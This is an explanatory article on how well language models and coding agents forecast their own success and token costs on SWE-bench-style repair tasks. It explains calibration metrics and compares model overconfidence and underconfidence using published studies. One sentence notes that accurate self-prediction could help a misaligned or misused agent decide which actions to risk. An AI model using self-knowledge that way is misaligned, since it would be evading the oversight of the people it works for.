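# How well language models predict their own success and cost on tasks, and which models promise too much or too little

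## What does it mean for a language model to predict its own success and cost?

Before a language model starts a task, its user can ask how likely it is to succeed and how much the attempt will cost. The model's answers are self-predictions, and researchers test them by having the model do the task and comparing the predictions with the results. Most of the recent tests use software repairs because a computer can grade a repair as passed or failed.

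One such repair is for a bug reported on GitHub in SymPy, an open-source Python library for symbolic mathematics. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) gave six models the title and full text of the bug report, along with the commands that would check the fix. They asked each model to "Estimate the probability that you could complete this task correctly in one attempt" and to predict the total number of tokens that one full attempt would use. Tokens are the units of text, often parts of words, by which companies bill for the use of a model. The outcomes came from separate runs in which the same models had proper programming tools. Fradkin and Krishnan did this for 93 tasks, which gave them 558 pairs of forecast and result.

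### The model, its tools and its budget

A model on its own answers one prompt and stops, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains. To repair a program, it needs a scaffold, which is software that shows it the files, runs the commands it writes, returns the results and ends the run at some limit of time, steps or money. The model and scaffold together make an agent. Some engineers use "harness" only for the part that runs the loop of commands and results, but Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "harness" and "scaffold" interchangeably.

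The question about the SymPy bug is slightly ill-posed because the answer depends heavily on the scaffold. On a common set of 50 tasks, Fradkin and Krishnan found that GPT-5.2 solved 37 when it could use an interactive shell, run the tests and revise its work. It solved only 24 in a plainer scaffold that took one patch per attempt and gave no test feedback, even though it had a second try at each task. Fradkin and Krishnan list the contents of their prompt as the task's identifier, title, text and checking commands, with no description of the scaffold. Some predictions that look like poor self-knowledge in such a test may therefore be reasonable guesses about a different set of tools.

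Cost depends on the set-up even more. Fradkin and Krishnan also ran GPT-5.2 through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and doubled the time limit from 15 minutes to 30. It solved 35 of the 50 repair tasks, eleven more than in the plain scaffold, but used 321 million tokens, over 70 times the plain scaffold's 4.4 million. A single figure for the cost of a task therefore holds only for a particular budget, which is usually not stated. Fradkin and Krishnan suggest that agents should eventually forecast the chance of success at each level of spending instead.

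Token counts alone don't determine how much a task costs in dollars. In September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed GPT-5.6 Sol at about 512,000 tokens, $1.15 and three minutes per task, and DeepSeek V4 Pro at about 764,000 tokens, $0.10 and four minutes. Both models used the same scaffold and solved about 96% of the tasks.

An agent's output varies from run to run, so Anthropic treats each task as having its own success rate, perhaps 90% for one and 50% for another. A forecast of 70% for the SymPy bug is then right if the agent would fix it in about 70 of 100 attempts. Experiments on long tasks usually run each task only once, and one pass or failure can't show that a forecast of 70% was wrong. Researchers therefore have to judge many forecasts together. The simplest check compares the mean stated probability (written p) with the pass rate, the share of tasks that the model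 completes. A model is overconfident if its mean p is above its pass rate and underconfident if it is below. Finer measures also check whether the model gave higher probabilities to the tasks it completed than to the ones it failed.

### Before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, describe an engineer who wants an agent to fix an error in a login service. Before writing any code, the model estimates a 72% chance of success. Partway through the work, the estimate is 78%. A reviewer built on the same model reads the finished patch and estimates 92%, and another reviewer, told to look for faults, estimates 85%. The patch fails. The example shows that a model's confidence is a different quantity before, during and after the work, though one case cannot show whether estimates usually change this way.

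An estimate made in advance must be based on the task itself, and researchers differ on how much of the task the model may examine first. Fradkin and Krishnan provided only text. Kaddour and colleagues let the model read files, search the code and look through the project's history, but not run or change anything. They worried that a model able to try a fix might judge its own partial solution instead of the task's difficulty.

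A reasoning model, which writes out hidden working before it replies, can solve an entire short task in that working and then "predict" a result it already has. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) prevents this by setting the allowance for hidden reasoning to zero on short tasks. The models then have to predict before they solve the task, but they are tested without one of their main strengths.

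During the work, an estimate can draw on what has happened so far. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) writes the target as

c_t ≈ P(Y = 1 | h_t)

where h_t is the history up to step t (the instructions, the agent's actions and the results that came back), Y is 1 if the task ends in success and 0 if it does not, and c_t is the confidence that the agent reports alongside its next action. The target is the end of the run, and the choice is deliberate. A long task usually has many good routes through it, so it is often unclear whether a given step was "correct", whereas the final tests give a plain yes or no.

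An agent estimates the total cost of a task at the start and only the remaining cost later. *TokenCast* (2026) has instructions for both cases. In *BAGEN* (2026), the prompt includes the number of turns the agent has taken and the tokens each one used. The agent must then either give a range for the tokens it still needs or answer "impossible" if the task will not fit in the budget.

Unlike cost, success can still be uncertain after the work is finished, because the patch may be wrong. But a model estimating success at that point can examine its patch, and it might judge the patch well while having little idea beforehand of what it can do. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) therefore uses estimates made in advance, when the model has no answer to check.

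In self-prediction, the forecaster and the worker are also sometimes separate instances of the same model. In their experiment on long tasks, Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent for a prediction after each of its actions. Kaddour and colleagues instead asked a fresh instance, which had its own instructions and looked at either the task or the other instance's work.

### From knowing an answer to finishing a task

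*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic study of models with up to 52 billion parameters, distinguishes two probabilities. P(True) is the probability that a model assigns to a particular answer being correct after it has been shown that answer. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, without reference to any particular answer.

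They trained an extra output on the model to produce P(IK) from the question alone. To make the training data, they had the model answer each trivia question 30 times, with some randomness in its choice of words. If 20 answers were right and 10 wrong, the question went into the data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know", so the output learned to give it a probability of two thirds. This worked very well on new trivia questions. On other material, such as arithmetic and code, the output still separated the questions the model could answer from those it could not, to a varying degree, but the probabilities were often far off and mostly too low.

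Kadavath and colleagues also tried having the model state its confidence as a percentage, but set that approach aside when early experiments brought no major gain. Lin and colleagues had more success. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) credits them with showing that GPT-3 could learn to express calibrated uncertainty in ordinary language. The agent experiments of 2025 and 2026 mostly rely on stated numbers, often from models that haven't been trained to give them.

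A model that predicts its own successes may only have learned which questions are hard for everyone. Kadavath and colleagues raised this doubt in a footnote, and it has persisted since. To test it, they compared two models of roughly equal ability that had been trained on different text. Each model predicted its own results slightly better than it predicted the other's, which suggests some self-knowledge.

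Kaddour and colleagues carried the idea over to agents under the name P(IS), "probability that I succeed":

P(IS) = P(agent built on M succeeds on t | I)

Here M is the model, t the task, and I whatever information is available when the model is asked. The notation barely changes, but the model is now forecasting something quite different. "Do I know the capital of France?" concerns a fact that the model either can or cannot produce, while P(IS) concerns whether a chain of file edits, commands and test runs will end well. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that tools and their surroundings add uncertainty from outside the model, and that errors can compound along such a chain because each step builds on the agent's earlier ones. Suppose a task takes 30 steps, each step has an independent 98% chance of going right, and no mistake can be undone. The whole run then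 succeeds only about 55% of the time. Real agents catch some of their mistakes, so a forecast must also allow for how often they recover.

### Who would use the forecasts

Suppose a finished repair is worth v dollars to its buyer, and an attempt succeeds with probability p and costs c dollars whether or not it works. The attempt brings in v × p − c on average, so it is worth making only when p is greater than c/v. Someone choosing between a strong, expensive model and a weak, cheap one can do this calculation for each model on each task. Someone setting a budget wants an agent to warn them early if it is about to exhaust the budget. Kaddour and colleagues have in mind a team that automatically accepts patches with high estimates of success and sends the doubtful ones to a human reviewer, which becomes dangerous if the estimates are poor. In a market where agents bid for tasks, their self-reports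 would help set prices.

These users don't strictly need the forecast to come from the model that will do the work. *Scout Before You Route* (2026) predicts success and cost from the internal activity of a small separate model as it reads the question. Fradkin and Krishnan concede that bidding adds little if an agent's self-assessment only repeats what the buyer already knows. Self-prediction is useful to the extent that it provides information an outsider lacks about a particular task.

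Accurate self-prediction would also help a misused or misaligned agent choose which actions to risk.

### The task sets

BigCodeBench, which Barkan and colleagues used for their short tasks, consists of 1,140 Python problems that a model can finish in a single reply. The longer tasks come from SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 real issues from 12 Python projects on GitHub. The model receives the issue and the unrepaired code, and it succeeds if certain hidden tests that failed before now pass and others still pass. SWE-bench Lite has 300 of these tasks, and Fradkin and Krishnan took their 93 tasks from it. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks that software engineers screened for fairness, and Barkan and colleagues used 499 of them. SWE-bench Pro is a separate and much harder set. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, drew its 1,865 problems from 41 projects. The reference solutions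 average 107 lines across four files, and every model tested in the paper solved fewer than 45% of the public problems. Kaddour and colleagues sampled 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro.

Newer models can now solve many of these tasks. Claude Opus 5 scores 97% on SWE-bench Verified in Vals AI's September 2026 list. Morph's *SWE-bench Pro* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5's 89.9% as the best developer-reported score on Pro, though the best score on a common scaffold was 61.5%.

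Both sets also contain faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 Verified tasks that one of its models did not reliably solve; 59.4% of them had serious flaws in the tests or the description. OpenAI later found roughly 30% of Pro's tasks broken, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. If a test rejects a correct fix, a model that rightly expected to produce one looks overconfident. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the published fixes from memory. A model that passes this way may look underconfident if it based its forecast only on the difficulty of the issue.

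### Overbidding and underbidding

An agent overbids when it promises more than it delivers, and underbids when it promises less. For example, a model overbids if it states a 90% chance of success across a set of tasks but completes 60% of them. These terms refer to the size of the promise, so they are easy to misread in a procurement auction, where agents compete to do a job and the lowest price wins. An overconfident agent in such an auction asks for too low a price, which could be mistaken for underbidding.

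In the simplest contract that Fradkin and Krishnan consider, the buyer pays only for success and the agent bears the cost of trying. If an attempt costs $1 and the agent succeeds half the time, it must charge $2 per success to break even on average. If it predicts an 80% chance of success, it will charge $1 divided by 0.8, or $1.25. It will then undercut an equally able rival with an accurate forecast, and lose an average of 37.5 cents per attempt. Underestimating the tokens it will use also makes its price too low. If it instead predicts a 40% chance of success, it will charge $2.50, and rivals will win jobs that it could have done profitably for less.

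## How do you measure whether the predictions are any good?

Suppose a model states its chance of success on ten tasks, attempts each one once and passes six. The results are invented and small enough to check by hand:

| Tasks | Stated probability (p) | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 90% | 3 | 1 |
| 5–8 | 80% | 2 | 2 |
| 9–10 | 60% | 1 | 1 |

The mean gap is the mean stated probability minus the pass rate. Here the mean stated probability is (4 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6) / 10 = 0.80 and the pass rate is 0.60, so the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points. This measure can hide errors because overestimates and underestimates cancel. A model that is 20 points too high on half its tasks and 20 points too low on the other half has a mean gap of zero.

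A calibration curve shows such errors separately. To draw one, researchers group the tasks by stated probability of passing and plot each group's pass rate against that probability. A perfectly calibrated model has all its points on the diagonal, and an overconfident one has points below it.

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the curve to one number. It is the average distance between stated probability and pass rate across the groups, weighted by the number of tasks in each:

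ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |mean p in group b − pass rate in group b|

Here n_b is the number of tasks in group b and N is the total. The model passes 75%, 50% and 50% of the tasks in the three groups, so the ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.20. The ECE equals the mean gap here only because the model's average prediction was too high in every group.

The Brier score, which doesn't require grouping, is the mean of (p − y)², where p is the predicted chance of a pass and y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A task predicted at 90% adds 0.01 to the sum if it passes and 0.81 if it fails. The ten tasks add up to 2.72, for a Brier score of 0.272, and lower is better. Unlike ECE, the Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, which means that a forecaster who believes the chance is 70% gets the best expected score by stating 70%.

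A Brier score of 0.272 means little without something to compare it with. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, worked out the score of a forecaster who states the same probability c every time. If r is the pass rate, that score is r(1 − r) + (c − r)², which is lowest when c equals r. On the ten tasks, always stating 60% would score 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Brier skill is the proportional improvement over this reference:

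Brier skill = 1 − Brier / (r(1 − r)) = 1 − 0.272 / 0.24 = −0.13

The model did worse than a constant forecast. The comparison favors the constant, because setting it requires knowing the pass rate, which a model facing a new set of tasks doesn't know. Yates makes this point with loan defaults, where a banker can state a sensible constant rate but a layperson probably can't.

Skill also makes it possible to compare forecasters who faced different tasks. In another of Yates's examples, the doctor with the worse Brier score, 0.23 against 0.13, has more skill. Of that doctor's patients, 45% had the disease, compared with only 10% of the other's. Always predicting those rates would have scored about 0.25 and 0.09, so only the doctor who scored 0.23 beat the constant forecast. Comparing the raw Brier scores of two models with different pass rates has the same problem.

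AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly picked pass had a higher p than a randomly picked failure, with a tie counting as half. It depends only on the order of the probabilities. The six passes and four failures make 24 pass-failure pairs. The pass had the higher p in 11 pairs, the failure had it in 5, and the other 8 were ties, so the AUROC is (11 + 4) / 24 = 0.625, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

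A model that states round numbers produces many ties, so the way ties are counted can change its score. The formula printed in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives no credit for ties and would score this model at 0.46, which looks worse than guessing. The paper also reports one minus the ECE and one minus the Brier score, so higher is better for both in its results.

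### Calibrated but useless, or informative but overconfident

Two more forecasters for the same ten tasks show why one measure isn't enough. The first gives every task a 60% chance of passing. The second gives 100% to the six tasks that will pass and 90% to the four that will fail.

| Forecaster | Mean gap | ECE | Brier | Skill | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model above | +0.20 | 0.20 | 0.272 | −0.13 | 0.625 |
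| Always 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 100% for passes, 90% for failures | +0.36 | 0.36 | 0.324 | −0.35 | 1.00 |

The constant forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a buyer decide which tasks to hand over. Both *CALIBER* (2026) and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) give this as their reason for reporting AUROC beside ECE. The other forecaster has the worst ECE and Brier score in the table, yet it separates passes from failures perfectly. It is the better of the two if the buyer has past results to check it against, because a buyer who noticed that tasks given a 90% chance of success always fail could refuse them. Without those results, the forecasts would badly mislead the buyer.

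Real forecasts can also have similar ECE but different "resolution". Resolution is the weighted mean of (pass rate in the group − overall pass rate)², so it is high when different stated probabilities go with different results. For the ten tasks it is only 0.015. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) predicted in advance that three ways of reading a model's confidence would differ in ECE, but the values were 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043, too close to tell apart. However, confidence derived from consensus in the model's behaviour had more than double the resolution of the confidence that the model put into words. The comparison is a little rough because the pooled figures for each kind of confidence come from different questions.

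Rabanser and colleagues found a similar split between calibration and discrimination when they compared older and newer models. They asked agents built on 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, to rate their confidence after finishing a task. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on simulated customer service but not on GAIA, a set of research and file-handling tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Better calibration therefore did not mean that models had become better at spotting their own failures on every kind of task.

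### What the Brier score is made of

A short piece of algebra separates the two abilities. The error on each task is p − y. The mean of a set of squares equals the square of their mean plus their variance, so

Brier = (mean p − pass rate)² + Var(p − y)

The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, which gives

Brier = (mean p − pass rate)² + Var(p) + Var(y) − 2Cov(p, y)

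For the ten tasks this is 0.04 + 0.012 + 0.24 − 2 × 0.01 = 0.272, as before. (The variances and the covariance here divide by ten, not nine.)

Var(y) equals r(1 − r), the score of the constant forecaster, and the model can't change it by stating different probabilities. The covariance, which Yates calls "the heart of forecasting skill", measures how well the predictions separate tasks the model passes from tasks it fails. It equals r(1 − r) times the difference between the mean p on tasks that passed and the mean p on tasks that failed. In the example those means are 81.7% and 77.5%, a difference of only about four percentage points.

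Var(p) lowers the skill score whenever a model's forecasts vary. If they vary for reasons unrelated to the outcome, the covariance does not offset this penalty. Skill is positive only if twice the covariance exceeds Var(p) plus the squared gap.

The squared gap is the easiest term to remove. Subtracting 20 points from every forecast doesn't change the variances or the covariance, and it lowers the Brier score from 0.272 to 0.232. Skill rises from −0.13 to +0.03 and ECE falls to 0.08. AUROC stays at 0.625 because the order of the forecasts hasn't changed, so they separate successes from failures no better than before. You have to estimate the size of the shift from earlier tasks, and the shifted probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%.

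The forecaster who stated 100% and 90% needs more than a shift. With 36 points off, its forecasts become 64% and 54%, and its Brier score falls from 0.324 to 0.194, which is still far from zero for someone who knows every outcome. An arrangement of the same identity by Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, shows what is left:

Brier = (mean p − pass rate)² + (σ_p − σ_y)² + 2(σ_p σ_y − Cov(p, y))

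Here σ_p and σ_y are the standard deviations of the forecasts and outcomes. None of the three terms can be negative. The last is zero when forecasts and outcomes are perfectly correlated, as they are for this forecaster. Its remaining error therefore comes entirely from its forecasts being too close together, and stretching them apart would remove it. Even the best combination of shifting and stretching would only reduce the original model's error to 0.2317.

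Kaddour and colleagues used much the same distinction to examine a change of wording. When they told GPT-5.2-Codex to look for bugs in a finished patch, its estimates fell by nearly the same amount on patches that worked (11 points) as on patches that didn't (12 points). Statistically rescaling the original estimates gave an ECE of 0.01, against 0.30 for the new wording, so for this model the new wording had no benefit that rescaling couldn't provide.

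### Scoring the decision

ECE measures how far the probabilities are from the observed frequencies, while the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) measures what would happen to someone who acted on the probabilities. In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who accepts the model's answer if its stated confidence s is at least some threshold t, and otherwise abstains. The user gains 1 for accepting a right answer, loses t/(1 − t) for accepting a wrong one, and gets 0 for abstaining. With these payoffs, an answer is worth accepting exactly when its true chance of being right is at least t.

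The payoffs also fit the buyer who gains v from a finished task and spends c on every attempt. That buyer earns v − c from a success and loses c on a failure. If t is set to the buyer's break-even point, c/v, these amounts are the payoffs above multiplied by v − c.

Since users differ in their thresholds, Wu and colleagues average over all values of t from 0 to 1. The user accepts for every t up to s, and adding up the payoffs over that range gives

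- s, if the answer is right;
- s + ln(1 − s), if it is wrong.

BAS is the mean of these values, and higher is better. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected score is s + (1 − q) ln(1 − s). Its slope with respect to s is 1 − (1 − q)/(1 − s), which is zero at s = q, so a model scores best on average by stating its true chance of being right. ECE does not guarantee this, because a model can reach an ECE of zero by stating its average success rate for every task.

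The BAS penalty for a wrong answer grows very fast with confidence. A wrong answer scores −0.19 at 50% confidence, −1.40 at 90% and −3.62 at 99%. A right answer at 1% confidence scores +0.01, even though that forecast is as far off as 99% confidence in a wrong answer. The Brier score gives both forecasts the same penalty, 0.98. On the ten tasks, the original model has a BAS of 0.16 and the constant forecaster 0.23. The forecaster with the perfect ranking has only 0.04, because a user who trusted its stated probabilities would accept four failures at 90%.

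On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Wu and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium had almost the same ECE (68.1% and 68.8%) and ranked their answers about equally well, but Llama's BAS was −2.97 and Mistral's was −1.26. Llama had made more of its errors at close to full confidence. That has little effect on ECE, which is an average distance, but it matters a great deal to someone relying on the answers.

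Wu and colleagues also give a made-up example of two models with equal ECE, but it is less convincing because they calculate "ECE" as the mean distance between each confidence and its outcome, without grouping the predictions. The constant forecaster above would score 0.48 by that measure instead of zero.

BAS would give a wrong answer at 100% confidence a score of minus infinity, so Wu and colleagues cap confidence at 99.99%, where a wrong answer scores about −8.2. For a model that often states 100%, the choice of cap can decide the result. The plain average over t also gives equal weight to cheap tasks and to tasks that cost nearly as much as they are worth. Wu and colleagues provide weighted versions for users concerned with a particular range of risks. With most of the weight on high thresholds, GPT-4o's score on competition mathematics falls from −5.1 to −13.6.

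### Measuring forecasts of cost

A forecast of tokens or dollars can miss by any amount, so it needs other measures. The simplest is the estimate-to-actual ratio. If a model predicts 5,000 tokens and the run uses 50,000, the ratio is 0.1.

Ratios don't average well. Take two runs that each use 10,000 tokens, for which the model predicted 5,000 and 20,000. The ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their ordinary mean of 1.25 suggests that the model overestimates by a quarter, although it was off by the same factor in each direction. The geometric mean, √(0.5 × 2) = 1, correctly shows no lean either way. It also hides the fact that both forecasts were poor. To measure the size of the errors, one divides the larger figure by the smaller for each run and takes the geometric mean of the results:

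typical factor of error = exp(mean of |ln(estimate / actual)|)

For these two runs it is 2.

Correlation measures whether forecasts rise with actual token use, so it can be perfect even when every forecast is badly wrong. Suppose four runs use 10,000, 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 tokens, and the model predicted 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000. The correlation is exactly 1, though every forecast is ten times too low. A buyer who knew this could correct the forecasts by multiplying them by ten, but anyone budgeting from the raw numbers would run out of money a tenth of the way through each job.

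The slope of log predicted tokens on log actual tokens shows whether the forecasts spread out as much as the actual token counts do. In the last example the slope is 1, because the forecast doubles when the actual count doubles. If a model predicts 2,000 tokens for a run that uses 10,000 and 4,000 for one that uses 160,000, the forecast doubles while the actual count grows sixteenfold, so the slope is log 2 / log 16 = 0.25. No single multiplier can correct both forecasts, because the first is too low by a factor of 5 and the second by a factor of 40.

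However, even a sensible forecaster can have a slope below 1. If it can't tell large jobs from small ones, it will guess near the middle, which flattens the slope. For the best possible forecast of the logarithm from limited information, the slope equals the square of the correlation. A correlation of 0.5 would go with a slope of 0.25, so interpreting the slope requires knowing the correlation too.

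How a study calculated its ratios is also worth checking. Fradkin and Krishnan report the median ratio for their six models as 0.02 in the main text and 0.19 in an appendix, and don't explain the difference. They inferred the actual token counts from dollar costs and an average price per token.

### Traps in the test itself

All of these formulas assume that the forecast is a forecast and that the outcome belongs to it. Neither is guaranteed.

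If a reasoning model solves a short task in its hidden reasoning before giving its prediction, its AUROC rises even though it is no better at predicting success before attempting a task. Barkan and colleagues therefore turned hidden reasoning off for their short Python tasks. They left it on for some models in their SWE-bench Verified experiment, because those repairs take many tool calls and a model can't finish one through hidden reasoning alone.

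How overconfident a model appears depends partly on how the prompt asks for its confidence. When Wu and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B for three candidate answers with a probability for each, instead of one answer and a confidence, its BAS on SimpleQA rose from −2.97 to −0.25. Across the five models they tested this way, accuracy and ranking hardly changed. The order of the reply may matter too. Fradkin and Krishnan asked for the probability first, then the token estimate, then an optional rationale, so a model that follows that order gives its probability before any reasons.

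Access to the repository may also change the answer. Comparing Fradkin and Krishnan's text-only forecasts with those of Kaddour and colleagues can't isolate this effect, because the two tests also used different tasks.

When the mean gap between forecasts and results is modest, the scaffold used for the outcome runs can determine whether the forecasts are too high or too low. In Fradkin and Krishnan's test, GPT-5.2's mean predicted chance of success was 63% over 93 tasks. On the common set of 50 tasks, it passed 74% with the stronger scaffold and 48% with the plainer one. If its mean prediction for those 50 was also about 63%, the same forecasts were 11 points too low for the stronger scaffold and 15 points too high for the plainer one.

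Faulty grading also distorts the measures. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service test. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped those tasks from their evaluation, the agents' calibration improved markedly.

Finally, the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times and turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' word choice wherever the provider allowed it. Results still varied, for reasons such as rounding errors and server load. Fradkin and Krishnan ran one of their 50-task experiments twice under nominally identical conditions and got 29 passes the first time and 23 the second.

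This variation limits how well any forecaster can score. For example, a model might pass half of its tasks 95% of the time and the other half 65% of the time, and predict exactly those probabilities. With one run per task, its expected Brier skill would still be only about 0.14 and its AUROC about 0.73. If it had the same 80% chance of passing each task, exact predictions would give a skill of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. A low AUROC can therefore mean either that the model is bad at predicting which tasks it will pass, or that its chance of passing varies little between tasks.

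### How much could be luck?

A pass rate r measured on N independent tasks has a standard error of √(r(1 − r)/N). With 93 tasks and a pass rate of 80%, that is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 93) = 0.041. The usual 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 8 percentage points. A model that passes 80% of the tasks might therefore have a true rate from 72% to 88%, and a mean gap of five points could easily be chance. Narrowing the range to 2 points either way would take about 1,500 tasks. For the ten invented tasks, the range is 30 points either way, so their 20-point gap would not be evidence of overconfidence.

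Testing more models on the same tasks adds less evidence than the number of results suggests. Fradkin and Krishnan's 558 pairs of forecast and result come from six models attempting the same 93 repairs. If those repairs happen to be easier than most, all six pass rates are too high.

ECE also tends to be too high on small samples. Each group's pass rate will differ from its stated probability by luck, and ECE counts every difference as an error. Both *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) and *V-ECE* (2026) point out that the grouped estimate comes out positive even for a perfectly calibrated model. For example, if 93 tasks fall into five equal groups with stated probabilities close to 80%, such a model will have an ECE of about 0.07 on average, rather than 0.

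AUROC measures ranking imprecisely when a test has few passes or few failures. Kaddour and colleagues used 100 tasks, and Gemini 3 Pro passed only 22 of them. Even for GPT-5.2-Codex, which passed 35, the estimates made before starting work had an AUROC of 0.62 with a 95% range from 0.50, which is no better than guessing, to 0.75, which is a fairly useful ranking.

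## Which models overestimate their chance of success, and which underestimate it?

In MarketBench, Fradkin and Krishnan asked six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI how likely they were to succeed at the same 93 repairs. Each model passed between 70 and 75 tasks, but their mean stated probabilities ranged from 61% to 93%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was overconfident, the three OpenAI models were underconfident, and Anthropic's two Claude models gave estimates close to their pass rates.

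The 93 tasks come from about a dozen established Python projects. Each model received one prompt per task, with random sampling turned off, and replied in a fixed, machine-readable format. The prompt included the task's identifier, which contains the project name and issue number, so a model that had seen the issue in training might have recognized it from the identifier alone. The outcomes came from runs in the stronger scaffold, which had an interactive shell and test feedback.

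| Model | Mean stated probability | Pass rate | Gap in points (95% margin) | Brier skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.9% | 80.6% | +12.3 (± 8.1) | −0.111 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | −1.6 (± 8.4) | +0.018 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | −4.1 (± 7.7) | +0.060 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | −13.3 (± 8.2) | −0.111 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | −13.9 (± 9.6) | −0.305 |
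| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | −17.4 (± 8.0) | −0.195 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 show the clearest contrast. Each passed 75 tasks and failed 18 on the same set, but Gemini's forecasts implied about 7 failures and GPT-5.2's about 34. Since their pass rates were the same, the 30-point difference between their gaps in predicted versus actual success comes entirely from the probabilities they stated.

The average across the six models hides the differences between them. On average, they predicted a 72.7% chance of success and passed 79.0% of the time, which looks like mild underconfidence, but only Claude Opus 4.5 had a gap close to that size.

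### Which gaps exceed sampling error?

Fradkin and Krishnan don't publish margins of error for the gaps, but their figures are enough to calculate them. The gap is the average of p − y over the 93 tasks, and the variance of p − y is the Brier score minus the squared gap. For GPT-5.2, a skill of −0.195 and a pass rate of 80.6% imply a Brier score of 0.187. Subtracting the squared gap of 0.030 leaves about 0.156. Dividing by 93 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 4.1 points, so the 95% margin is 8.0 points. (Recovering Brier scores from the skills in this way seems safe. The six results average 0.1836, and Fradkin and Krishnan report a mean of 0.1835.)

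Gemini's overconfidence and the underconfidence of all three GPT models are larger than their margins, and remain significant at the 5% level after a correction for testing six models at once. The gaps for Opus and Sonnet are well within what chance could produce, so the data can't show whether either Claude model is overconfident or underconfident.

These margins account for random variation in the tasks sampled and the outcomes of the runs, but not for the choice of scaffold, which matters much more for the GPT models than for Gemini. GPT-5.2 is underconfident only when its predictions are compared with its results in the stronger scaffold. Lower predictions would also be reasonable if the model interpreted "one attempt" in the prompt as a single patch without feedback.

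Differences in tools probably don't explain Gemini's overestimate. Worse tools would have widened the gap, and better tools would have had to raise its pass rate to 93% to close it. On the 50 tasks that Fradkin and Krishnan used to compare scaffolds, even assigning each task to whichever of the six models could solve it would have passed only 42, or 84%. Faulty tests might account for some of Gemini's 18 failures, but to close the gap, they would have to have wrongly rejected about 11 correct repairs.

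### Wrong level or wrong tasks?

Fradkin and Krishnan report only each model's total Brier skill, but the Brier identity separates the loss from a wrong average from the effect of varying the forecasts. Dividing the identity by r(1 − r), where r is the pass rate, gives

skill = −(mean p − r)² / (r(1 − r)) + (2Cov(p, y) − Var(p)) / (r(1 − r))

The first term is the skill the model would have had if it had stated its mean probability for every task. For GPT-5.2 it is −(0.632 − 0.806)² / 0.156, or −0.195. The second term is the skill the model gained or lost by giving different probabilities to different tasks. Only the middle column below comes from Fradkin and Krishnan. The others are calculated from the mean probabilities, pass rates and skills they report.

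| Model | Skill if it always stated its mean | Reported skill | Effect of varying its forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.011 | +0.060 | +0.071 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.002 | +0.018 | +0.020 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.195 | −0.195 | 0.000 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | −0.108 | −0.111 | −0.003 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.096 | −0.111 | −0.015 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.103 | −0.305 | −0.202 |

GPT-5.2's skill is below zero only because its forecasts are too low on average. Adding 17.4 points to each forecast would have brought its skill to zero, ignoring any forecasts that this pushed above 100%. The same is nearly true of GPT-5.2-pro and Gemini, except that Gemini's forecasts are too high on average.

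GPT-5.2 may have had some idea which tasks it would pass, even though the effect is zero. The effect is zero if its forecasts never vary, but also if their variance equals twice their covariance with the outcomes. In the second case, a forecast 20 points higher would go with a pass rate about 10 points higher on average. The forecasts would then contain information but exaggerate the differences between tasks, and the gain from the information would cancel the loss from the exaggeration. The published averages don't show which case applies.

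GPT-5-mini's average forecast was off by about as much as GPT-5.2-pro's, but its skill was far worse because variation in its forecasts lowered the score by another 0.20. Forecasts unrelated to the results would produce a loss of this size if their standard deviation were 19 points. GPT-5-mini's forecasts might instead have been somewhat informative but even more spread out. Either way, raising them all by 14 points would still leave its skill well below that of the constant forecast. A user would also have to pull the forecasts closer together, or ignore them and use the pass rate.

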